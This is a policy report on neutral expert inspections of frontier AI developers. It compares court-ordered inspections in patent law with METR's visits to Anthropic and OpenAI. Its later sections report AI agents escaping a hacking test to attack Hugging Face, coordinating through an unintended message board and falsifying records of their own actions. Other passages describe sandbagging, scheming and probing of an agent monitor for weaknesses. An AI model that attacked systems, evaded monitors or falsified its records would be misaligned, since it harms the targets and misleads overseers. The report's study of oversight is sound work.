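# Neutral expert inspections of AI developers

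## What is a neutral expert inspection, and what problem would it solve?

A neutral expert inspection is a visit to a company by a technical specialist who takes orders from neither the company nor the people checking on it. The specialist examines systems, reads records and talks to staff for a limited time, then reports on questions set in advance. Courts already use such specialists in disputes over technology. Such specialists could also inspect the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Here, "developer" means a company of this kind, and "overseer" means anyone outside it with a duty or a right to check it, such as a regulator, a court or a public body.

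The device is a response to information asymmetry, a situation in which one party knows things that another party needs and cannot see.

### What the developer knows and the overseer does not

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treated AI governance as partly an information problem. Policymakers cannot write sensible rules for a model without reliable information about what it can do and how well its developer controls it. Much of that information comes from the developer, which also has the most to lose from bad news.

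A regulator might have only the safety report that a developer published with a new model. The report could contain test scores, a description of the safeguards, and a statement that the developer monitors the AI agents its own staff use. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as writing and running code.) All of this may be true, but the regulator has no way to check.

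Some of what the regulator lacks is basic factual information, such as what data the developer trained the model on, which tests it ran but left out of the report, and whether the company is already using a stronger model internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that public information rarely lets a reader tell the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was in a worse position in May 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had set off a debate about cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the model, while the British AI Security Institute had tested it directly.

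The rest is conduct, meaning whether people inside the company do what the report describes. A monitor may exist but cover only part of what the agents do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would have to examine to find out, including the share of agent activity that passes through the monitor, the rules that decide which activity gets a weaker monitor, the number of alarms that a filter discards before anyone reads them, and how quickly someone reviews the remaining alarms. A developer can leave all of these out of a safety report.

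Inspectors will find a developer's undisclosed conduct harder to verify than an undisclosed fact. They may be able to settle a question by looking at a test result once, but a safeguard that worked on the day of a visit can lapse a week later, and the only record of what staff did last month may be logs that the company itself keeps.

The developer doesn't know everything either. Anderljung and colleagues note that tobacco companies concealed data on the harm their products did for about fifty years, and they expect AI developers to face similar temptations. They add that developers may prefer not to look for problems, and that even an earnest developer will miss flaws in systems this hard to understand. An inspector therefore can't rely on the developer's files alone, because they won't include results from tests that nobody ran.

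Brundage and colleagues want developers to disclose more than they do, but doubt that disclosure alone would be enough. Some details would help criminals get round a model's safeguards, some are legitimate commercial secrets, and many mean little to a reader without the training to interpret them. There is therefore still a need for someone who can see the confidential material and understand it.

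### What there is to see inside a model

A model of this kind is in practice a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the file has the model. When someone types a question, the model computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, to produce an answer. Researchers can study the activations for clues to what is happening inside the model.

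During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Checkpoints matter to an inspector because they can reveal problems that the finished model no longer shows. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming, in which a model seems to follow instructions while pursuing some other goal, may appear midway through training and disappear by the end.

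Many models also write out working notes before they answer. The unedited notes are called the raw reasoning, or "chain of thought", and users often see only a summary of them. The internals consist of the weights, activations, raw reasoning, training data, code and logs.

Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, usually through an API, the online connection that customers' software uses to send requests. White-box access also includes the model's weights and activations. Gray-box access falls between the two and might include the raw reasoning but not the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators work with black-box access.

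This has already limited real evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, cites a warning from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that the set-up for its early tests of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". In other words, o3 could have underperformed on purpose, and METR might not have noticed. The institute concludes that nobody could have detected this without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Even that might not have been enough, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a model can learn to make its reasoning sound harmless.

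### Testing, inspecting, auditing, embedding

People use the terms for outside scrutiny loosely, although the jobs differ a good deal. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary document at the White House in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable.

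Remote testing is the most common form of evaluation. An evaluator sends a model questions or tasks, typically from outside the company and through an API, and analyses the responses. This provides information about the model but almost none about the company's conduct. Even the findings about the model may not apply to other situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test.

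In an inspection, an outside expert visits the place where the developer's systems, records and staff are, with a short list of questions and a fixed end date. One question might be whether the monitor covers every agent that the developer says it covers. The inspector reports what was true that week and does not judge the company as a whole.

A full audit comes closer to a verdict. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets given standards. An audit needs criteria to check against, and it usually covers a period of time and takes a team. Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law. Audits also come in levels,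 depending on how much the auditors take on trust.

The newest of the four is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of its own staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a November 2026 notice for a workshop on the subject, defines it as including access to internal models, systems, staff and documents "over an extended period". How close the access comes to an employee's has to be checked in each case. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complain that the assessors OpenAI admitted that month would see far less than its staff do.

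The boundary between inspections and embedded assessments blurs in practice. Charnock and colleagues count two 2026 visits, three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, as embedded assessments, but by length and scope they were inspections. Access and length of stay are separate choices, so a short visit can include deep access.

### One specialist between the two sides

In its simplest form, a neutral expert inspection starts with the overseer listing the questions it needs answered. A specialist with no stake in the outcome then goes into the company and examines the code, logs, weights or test results that bear on those questions. The specialist sends back answers with enough reasoning for the overseer to judge them, while the underlying material stays at the company.

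In the monitoring example, the regulator might receive a finding that the monitor covered 90% of agent activity in a sample the expert drew, and that the other 10% included agents able to reach the model's weights. The regulator could act on this finding without ever receiving the monitor's source code or anybody's messages, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

Companies already accept similar arrangements in other settings. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, prospective buyers of a business, and security testers hired to break into a company's networks, all of whom see sensitive material under strict terms.

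Sending a single person limits how many people hold the secrets and lets the overseer know exactly who is responsible for the findings. It also requires little from a field in which, as Charnock and colleagues note, few organisations can do the work. But one person may not be able to do enough of it.

### Five tests of fair access

An overseer needs reliable findings, and a developer is entitled to keep real secrets. Access is fair when it meets both demands, and five tests determine whether it does.

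1. The expert sees what matters. Black-box access fails if the question is about staff conduct, and so does a tour of systems that the developer picked. Anderljung and colleagues remark that whoever controls access has in effect a veto over the scrutiny.
2. The expert understands it. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different training from judging monitoring software. Either job also takes time and computing power.
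3. The expert can check that it is genuine. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could likewise prepare a model or a set of logs for a visit. Brundage and colleagues add what they call the completeness problem: everything on show may be real while something important stays out of sight.
4. The expert is free to report it. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. In a similar spirit the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls for freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.
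5. The expert does not leak what is legitimately secret. Nobody can recall stolen weights. Embarrassment is no secret, though: Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad.

Most of this has precedents. Anderljung and colleagues proposed six requirements for outside scrutiny, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Genuineness is not a separate requirement, though they cite the Volkswagen case as a reason for a searching attitude. It is also missing from the topics the European Commission listed for its workshop, which include evaluators' qualifications, their access and the grounds on which a developer may redact a report. The Commission describes that list as open-ended, but the omission is striking because an expert who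 meets every other requirement can still report honestly on something the developer staged.

The tests also conflict with one another. Wider access gives the expert more secrets that could leak. Sending one person protects those secrets but makes it harder to meet the demand for understanding. Anderljung and colleagues hold that no single individual or team has all the expertise a general-purpose model requires.

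### The closest existing arrangements

Outside AI regulation, the closest parallel to a neutral expert inspection is a court-appointed expert who examines one party's technology. Inside AI companies, the closest is probably METR's visit to Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring agents. Like an inspection, the visit involved one specialist working on site with a narrow brief, but it depended on Anthropic's consent, and no overseer had sent the specialist.

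Most other schemes rely on organisations or several people. California's laws of September 2026 set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a registry of evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to admit multiple organisations. Advocates of AI inspection often cite nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

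European law lets the Commission appoint one expert or several to evaluate an AI model. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's written answers are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint "independent experts" to do this on its behalf, and the detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), refer to "an independent expert".

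The European Commission has strong inspection powers on paper. Its access may extend to source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and everything an employee can reach. It may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the Commission does with the model. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months and assess the expert's information security. It can pick experts from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel, whose 60 members it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

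The AI Office has begun by asking developers for information. It sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the Office can conduct its own evaluation. Even then, the access rules cover a model and the systems around it, and include no express right to question staff. An expert working under these rules could uncover many hidden facts and still have to rely on the developer's documents to learn how its staff behave.

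## How do courts send a neutral expert into a company?

Judges faced the problem of hidden evidence long before AI regulators did, and patent law has the most developed answers. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. If the invention is a product on sale, the owner can buy a suspected copy and take it apart. If it is a manufacturing method, a large machine that never leaves the factory, or software, the proof is usually on the suspected copier's premises. The Japan Patent Office's *査証制度の創設* (2020), a commentary on Japan's inspection law, describes infringement as tempting and easy to commit but hard to discover.

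Small suppliers who accuse a bigger customer of taking their designs also struggle to prove it. Hong, in *기술탈취 ‘장벽’ 허문 K-디스커버리법 본회의 통과… 솜방망이 처벌 논란 없앤다*, cites a Korean survey in which 73% of companies that had lost technology named the difficulty of proof as a main problem. Fewer named the length or cost of lawsuits.

Courts ordinarily use a document order, which requires a company to hand over papers. Son (2026) explains in *The introduction of K-Discovery* that Korean plaintiffs got little from these orders because they had to name documents they had never seen, the company had many grounds for refusing, and a company that ignored the order faced almost no penalty. Yeom and Lee (2021) add in *Korean Discovery in Revised Bill of Patent Act* that nobody could check whether the company had destroyed or left out evidence. A regulator that sends written questions to an AI developer can't check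 this either.

### Germany: two orders and a surprise visit

German courts get an expert into a factory by combining two orders. The first opens independent evidence proceedings, a procedure in the Code of Civil Procedure for obtaining an expert's opinion before anyone has sued. The judge appoints the expert and writes the questions the expert must answer, typically whether a certain machine has each feature of the patented invention. But this order gives the expert no right to enter, so the judge also issues an interim injunction that requires the company to tolerate the inspection. The regional court in Düsseldorf developed this combination, which lawyers call the Düsseldorf procedure.

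Under Section 140c of the German Patent Act, in force since 2008, a patent owner seeking an inspection must show a sufficient probability of infringement and must need the inspection to establish its claim. The judge must refuse a disproportionate inspection. Sufficient probability is well short of proof. A sales brochure might be enough if it advertised results that, as far as engineers know, only the patented method can achieve.

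The judge usually decides without hearing the company, because a warning would give it time to alter the machine. The company learns of the order when the expert arrives, normally with a bailiff. The judge picks the expert, though the applicant often suggests a name. The company can challenge the expert for bias on the same grounds as a judge. But it first hears the name on the day of the visit, so the expert may have seen everything before the company makes its challenge.

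The expert may, within the terms of the order, examine, measure and photograph the machine and have it run. The applicant has to stay away, though its lawyers and patent attorneys may usually attend if they keep what they learn secret, even from their client.

The expert then sends a written report to the court, and the company can object before the applicant reads it. In its 2009 *Lichtbogenschnürung* decision, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, approved the usual compromise. The applicant's named lawyers may read the report if they keep it from their client. The company must explain in detail which passages would reveal secrets, and the judge then decides whether the client may also see the report, and with what deletions. If the expert found signs of infringement, the applicant's interest in seeing the report usually prevails.

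If a company disobeys the court by refusing entry, the judge can fine it up to 250,000 euros or have its managers detained. A bailiff can overcome resistance by force, but breaking into the premises requires a separate search order. If there was no infringement, Section 140c entitles the company to compensation from the applicant for the harm the inspection caused.

### Japan: an inspection with notice

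Japan's reformers took Germany as their model but gave up surprise inspections. Managing IP's *Japan*, written in 2019 by the Osaka lawyer Takanori Abe, recounts that the government suspended its first proposal because manufacturers feared someone might use an alleged search for evidence to get into a factory and steal trade secrets. A revised version became Article 105-2 of the Patent Act in 2019, and courts have been able to order inspections, called *sashō*, since 1 October 2020.

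The patent owner has to sue before asking for an inspection, and the court hears the company before deciding. Chambers' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists four conditions. The inspection must be necessary for collecting evidence. There must be reasonable grounds for suspecting infringement. The court must expect that no other means would produce the evidence. And the inspection must not be inappropriate, for instance because of the burden on the company.

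Either side can appeal the decision immediately, so a company can contest the order before an inspector visits. Abe quotes Shitara, a former chief judge of Japan's Intellectual Property High Court, as calling this very unusual by international standards and a concession to defendants.

The court chooses a neutral technical expert as the inspector. Either party can challenge the choice if something would keep the inspector from doing the job in good faith, and an inspector who leaks secrets commits a crime. At the factory or office, the inspector may ask questions, request documents, run machines, take measurements, conduct experiments and do anything else the court has permitted. The inspector may not enter the premises of third parties.

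One member of the committee that designed Japan's inspection system wanted the plaintiff's lawyer to attend inspections, to see whether the inspector's report matched what was there. The majority gave priority to protecting trade secrets, so neither the plaintiff nor the lawyer may attend. Japanese plaintiffs therefore lack a check that German applicants have. If the inspector overlooks a machine in the next room, nobody on the plaintiff's side will know it exists.

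The court filters the report in several steps, which *特許訴訟制度の充実*, an outline of the 2019 bill, sets out as a flow chart:

1. The inspector submits the report to the court, which sends a copy to the inspected company only.
2. The company has two weeks to ask the court to withhold all or part of it from the plaintiff.
3. The judge reads the disputed passages in private and weighs the need to prove infringement against the need for secrecy.
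4. If the judge wants the plaintiff's view on a passage, the judge may show it to the plaintiff's lawyer. Showing it to the plaintiff in person takes the company's consent.
5. Either side can appeal against the judge's decision, and the plaintiff then receives whatever remains of the report.

Abe says the fourth step worried industry most. Without it, a judge would have to decide what matters to the plaintiff's case based only on the company's arguments.

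If a company turns the inspector away, the judge may accept as true whatever the plaintiff wanted the inspection to prove. The system depends on that penalty rather than on forced entry.

### South Korea: a law that starts in 2028

South Korea's National Assembly passed the newest of these systems on 29 January 2026 as an amendment to the Mutually Beneficial Cooperation Act, which governs dealings between large companies and their smaller suppliers. The amendment will take effect on 20 February 2028 and will cover only claims for damages over misused technical data, according to *Korea Introduces K-Discovery* (2026), a briefing from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

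Lawmakers have proposed inspections in patent cases since 2020, but the Patent Act does not provide for them so far. In March 2026 Shin & Kim's *2025년 주요 판례 및 2026년 주요 개정 법령 정리* (2026) listed five patent bills that would allow them, all still in committee, and in June Son described extending inspections to patent cases as under discussion. On 20 August the Assembly eased the problem of proof in another way, by voting to make the competition regulator hand over its case files when a court needs them for a damages suit (Kim, *손해배상 소송에 공정위 자료 제출 의무화…피해기업 입증 쉬워진다*).

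Under the 2026 amendment, one party applies and the court decides. According to Shin & Kim, the test is whether the evidence is necessary to prove the misuse or calculate the damage. Yeom and Lee report that the 2020 patent bill would also have had the judge consider whether infringement was highly likely and whether the evidence could come from elsewhere.

A Korean court appoints one or more experts, who may be technical officers of the court, specialist advisers, lawyers, patent attorneys or others whom the Supreme Court's rules will name. At least one must be a qualified lawyer, according to Shin & Kim's *상생협력법상 기술자료 유용행위 관련 손해배상 소송에 도입된 한국형 디스커버리 제도* (2026), so an engineer without a law licence can go only with a lawyer. Herald Business' *기술뺏긴 中企 보호, 이제 시작이다*, a contributed article from early 2026, calls for a pool of experts, Supreme Court rules and guidelines for companies. The rules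 may also have to settle how a company can object to an expert.

On site, the experts may question staff, read and copy documents, and run, measure and test equipment. They may not examine confidential communications between the company and its lawyers if the company invokes that protection, as Chambers' *Korea's new K-Discovery system to take effect in some litigation contexts* explains. Yoon & Yang's *Shifting Dynamics in Technology Disputes* (2026), from another Seoul firm, predicts that this exception will be the most effective defence, and advises companies to involve lawyers in preparing internal reports. An AI developer could likewise involve lawyers in its reviews of safety incidents.

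Trade secrets get less protection than legal advice. Even a secret that has nothing to do with the suit must stay in the report if it is essential for proving or calculating the damage. The court limits who may read the report, and can restrict access to the applicant's lawyer. Abe writes that Japan considered a lawyers-only rule but put it off because plaintiffs there may represent themselves, and a plaintiff without a lawyer would have no one to read the report.

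If the company refuses or obstructs the inspection, the court may accept the applicant's version of the facts as true. It can also fine the company up to 100 million won, about $70,000, and individual executives or employees up to half that. The fine is trivial for a large company, so the risk of an adverse finding has to be its main reason to comply.

The amendment also lets the court order a company to preserve evidence for up to a year, with a possible extension. The court can do this even before a lawsuit if one is reasonably likely. Anyone who deliberately destroys the material can go to prison for up to seven years. A company that has to keep updating its electronic records can, with permission, give the court a copy of their current state and continue updating them. AI developers replace models and overwrite logs all the time, so an inspector would benefit from such an order before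 the visit.

### France: the applicant brings its own expert

French patent owners use a seizure procedure called *saisie-contrefaçon*, in which the expert isn't neutral. The owner asks a judge in Paris, without telling the company, for an order allowing a bailiff to describe the suspect goods or process and take samples and documents. In principle the owner doesn't have to show that infringement is probable. Article L615-5 of the Intellectual Property Code allows the bailiff to bring experts designated by the owner. French courts don't accept the owner's employees as experts, but they do accept its patent attorney.

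An expert of this kind knows the patent thoroughly and has a strong motive to search hard, but that motive also makes it risky for a company to let the expert see its other secrets. French law limits the damage afterwards. A judge can keep sensitive material under seal while deciding what to give the applicant, and an applicant who doesn't sue within about a month loses the benefit of the seizure.

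In a similar arrangement for AI, a developer's critics would choose the expert who visits. Today, developers mostly choose their own evaluators. A court-appointed expert avoids partiality toward either side, but may search less eagerly than an opponent would.

### How often courts use these powers

There are few public figures on how often courts use these inspections. French lawyers treat the seizure as the normal way to open a patent case. German courts, especially the one in Düsseldorf, routinely order inspections, but they decide without notifying the other side and publish few of the orders, so the orders are hard to count. Korea will have no figures before 2028.

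In Japan the people who shaped the system expected inspections to be rare. The official committee compared the power to a "sacred sword", which Shitara took to mean a last resort that courts should seldom use. Abe expected courts to follow that view, but warned that if the conditions were too strict, courts would order so few inspections that the power would become unusable from disuse. The four conditions are deliberately strict. Munakata, then head of the Japan Patent Office, had tightened them as a first step to address industry's fears, and planned to watch how courts applied them. Because one condition is that no other means will do, inspections come last, and the company has had plenty of warning by the time the appeals are over.

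Japan's courts already had a similar tool, which let judges examine disputed documents in private. Managing IP's *How is evidence collection and trade secret protection managed during litigation?* reports that judges used it so rarely that a 2016 judgment attracted attention simply because the court had done so.

Munakata also suggested that few orders might be needed because a company that knows the court could send an inspector may hand over its evidence early to avoid the visit. If so, a low number of inspections would be a sign of success. But inspections could also be rare because the law has little effect. To find out which, one would need to know whether Japanese defendants have disclosed more since 2020. As written, the Japanese law looks like a weaker deterrent than Germany's, because a defendant who expects to win an appeal has little reason to volunteer anything.

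### Why a single expert needs a narrow question

In a patent, the "claim" that defines the invention is in effect a list of features. Chambers explains that under Japanese law a product directly infringes only if it has every feature on the list. An inspector therefore arrives with specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the machine heats the glass above a stated temperature before pressing it. A second expert who examined the same machine should give the same answers.

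Courts also require applicants to be specific about the visit itself. The Tokyo District Court's *査証手続の運用に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2020), guidance issued the day the Japanese system began, has separate entries on how applicants should describe the objects to be inspected and the measures they want.

The rest of the procedure depends on this precision. The judge can find a suitable expert because the patent identifies the technical field. Redaction is manageable because any passage that doesn't bear on one of the features can be removed. The penalty for refusal is that the judge may accept the other side's allegation as true, so the allegation must be definite.

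The question "Is this model safe?" has none of these features. Someone first has to decide which dangers count, for which users, and how much risk is tolerable. An expert on biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. An expert who finds no faults in a week still knows little about the faults there was no time to look for. A judge couldn't sensibly redact the report, because almost any fact about a model might be relevant to its safety. If the developer refused entry, a court could rule that its model be treated as unsafe, but a regulator still wouldn't know what was wrong with it.

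One person's answer to such a broad question is an opinion, and the developer can always hire another expert who disagrees. The overseer, who needed an expert to judge the model, would not know enough to decide which expert is right.

### Two AI questions that are narrow enough

Some questions about AI resemble a patent claim. An overseer might ask whether customers are using the same model that the developer tested for its published safety report. The expert could compute a digital fingerprint (a short code derived from a file's contents) of the weights on the machines that serve customers and compare it with the fingerprint in the test records. The expert would then compare the settings around the model, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, and report either that everything matches or what differs.

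Some of the differences may be innocent. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint, so the expert would also need the compression records. But the job has a clear end, one competent engineer could do it, and a competitor could learn nothing from the fingerprints about how the model works.

Another suitable question concerns training data. Suppose a developer has stated that it removed 2,000 specified papers on dangerous viruses before training. The expert could search the final training data for each paper and report how many turned up, without publishing the list, which might help someone looking for dangerous papers. The overseer and the developer would have to agree beforehand on what counts as finding a paper, such as a run of fifty identical words, much as the parties to a patent case argue over what a term in the claim means.

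The finding would also be easy to overstate. If the expert found none of the 2,000 papers, the developer would have kept its word about them, but the model might still have learned the same facts from textbooks or website summaries. Determining whether the model can help someone make a virus takes different tests and probably a different expert.

### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

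A patent owner's suspicion of infringement meets the threshold for a court order, and the text of the patent sets out what the expert should check. An overseer of AI may have neither a suspicion nor such a text. German and Japanese courts require a showing that a breach is probable. A regulator that wants to check a developer routinely can't show this, so it would need a power to inspect that doesn't depend on suspicion. It would also have to write its own list of features to check. The developer's published promises are the obvious place to start, since they are specific and the developer can hardly object to showing that it keeps them. But a developer that promises little would then face few questions.

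In patent cases, an opponent also checks the report for mistakes. Shin & Kim point out that in American lawsuits the parties obtain the original documents and question each other's experts. In the Korean system, the expert's report is itself the main evidence. An overseer that can't see the underlying material depends even more on the expert having looked in the right place.

Deciding where to inspect is harder for an AI developer than for a factory, because the developer may run its model in data centres that belong to another company, possibly in another country. A rule like Japan's, which keeps inspectors out of third parties' premises, could prevent them from examining the machines that hold the model's weights. Shin & Kim write that in Korea it remains unsettled whether an inspection covers data that staff can reach only through a foreign parent company's cloud storage.

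Finally, the expert may examine only what the judge's order allows. Suppose an expert sent to compare fingerprints noticed that some of the developer's AI agents were running without any monitoring. That might be the most important finding of the inspection, but a patent-style order would not let the expert investigate it. Courts accept that limit because a patent owner is only entitled to know about its own patent. An overseer responsible for public safety would want the expert to be able to report the discovery and to request a second order.

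## What have outside experts learned on short visits to AI companies?

The first outside experts to work inside AI companies came by invitation rather than by court order. METR sent one employee to Anthropic in March 2026 and led an investigation at OpenAI that summer. The Anthropic visit took about 15 person-days on site, assuming five-day weeks, and the OpenAI investigation took 18, with three people there for six days. At Anthropic, the employee attacked a live system, while the OpenAI team had to reconstruct past events from records the company gave them.

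### Three weeks at Anthropic

A METR employee had three weeks to attack part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

This is the best evidence so far that one specialist can learn something important on a short visit. The task suited one person because the visitor could see directly whether an attack got past the monitor, without having to trust Anthropic's own figures. Working inside the company also helped. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for remote testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the real thing.

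The visit was narrow in scope, however. By Charnock and colleagues' reckoning, METR's employee tested most of what matters about the monitors' coverage and accuracy. But METR's published account doesn't mention any check of what happens after an alarm. An overseer could learn from it how an agent might evade a monitor, but not whether anyone at Anthropic would act in time if the monitor caught the agent.

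The findings also go out of date. Developers keep changing their monitors as they add new models and agent tools, and METR's employee made only one visit, with a tentative plan for another. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. As far as the public account shows, the employee had no agreed way to take the matter further if Anthropic had refused. METR later included the findings in a report on several developers, where it warned that some supporting context was missing but did not mark each omission.

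Charnock and colleagues see a trade-off in any visit with a fixed end date. The company can plan desks, supervision and staff time around it, so it is more willing to agree. But nobody knows how long the work will take until they understand the system, and a visitor with a deadline may not follow up an unexpected lead. Charnock and colleagues also worry that companies will invite inspectors mainly when they expect good news. Anthropic's visitor reported bad news, but a single visit is only weak evidence against that worry.

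### The OpenAI inquiry and its terms

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated by leaving messages for each other on an internal OpenAI system that nobody had intended as a message board. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

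On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log their agents' misbehaviour and examine the worst cases in depth to find out what "motives" lay behind them and how training had produced those motives. Ideally, outsiders would carry out these investigations or at least review them. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

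Two METR employees did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research. They published the terms along with their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026). The two sides had settled on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
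3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and if so how?
7. Did the nature of the hacking test contribute to the behaviour?

Courts give experts similar lists of questions when sending them to inspect factories, but most of the questions here are much more open than a judge would allow. An engineer could answer the first from OpenAI's records, but answering the fourth requires following the thinking of more than a thousand agents over several days and deciding which parts of it mattered.

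Six of the questions resemble ones in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh and had an interest in the answer, because a "yes" would put part of the blame on a test that others had designed. METR gave a partial yes. Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded much of what an overseer would want to know. The researchers could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix it. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised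 message boards as early as May, and that they kept compromising its systems after 13 July.

METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text.

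METR's researchers knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a court would not want its expert to be influenced by the prospect of future invitations.

### How two days became six

The researchers arrived on the evening of 29 July and expected to finish by the end of the 31st. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full collection of 1.2 million message board entries, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

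OpenAI had chosen these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the security flaws the agents used. This is a sensible way to find the most dramatic material quickly, but it gives a poor picture of how the whole break-in worked, because an agent could help the others without using any of the search terms. The researchers told OpenAI in their first draft that they couldn't reach confident conclusions.

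OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they measured how much was missing from their collection of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI tools look for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the tools traced only three of those to a transcript in the collection. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then did the same with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

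For two visits, the researchers had been studying a mass attack with less than a third of the evidence. They discovered this only because they could compare the transcripts with the message board, which was a fuller record. An inspector who received only the 285 transcripts could not have made this check.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search. It looked for every ExploitGym transcript from the week of the attack that contained the message board's address, and found 1,196. Combined with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers repeated their test with 100 new messages. The tools traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and matched six of the other seven to a likely author. METR estimates that it obtained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing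 because transcripts broke off early or resets wiped part of an agent's history.

The fuller data changed the findings substantially. After the second visit, the researchers knew roughly what kinds of messages the agents had sent, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation had been. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read a message, and what the reader did next. They could then put the events in order and describe large joint projects, in which some agents assigned work to others.

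On the third visit, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

The most worrying discovery for future inspectors was that about 7% of the transcripts contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this, and the researchers learned of it only on the last visit. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones, because a successful falsification might leave no trace.

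The researchers could not question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. The team therefore could not rerun an agent's situation with one detail changed to see whether it would behave differently. They could read the reasons an agent gave for joining the attack, but even with more transcripts they could not have tested whether those reasons explained what it did.

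The visitors also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask staff to retrieve data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, roughly eight of them on the first visit. The conversations covered the agents and how the company had assembled the datasets. METR describes the researchers as forthcoming. Their explanations of the datasets were especially useful because the gaps came from how OpenAI had searched, which the transcripts did not show.

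### More text than anyone can read

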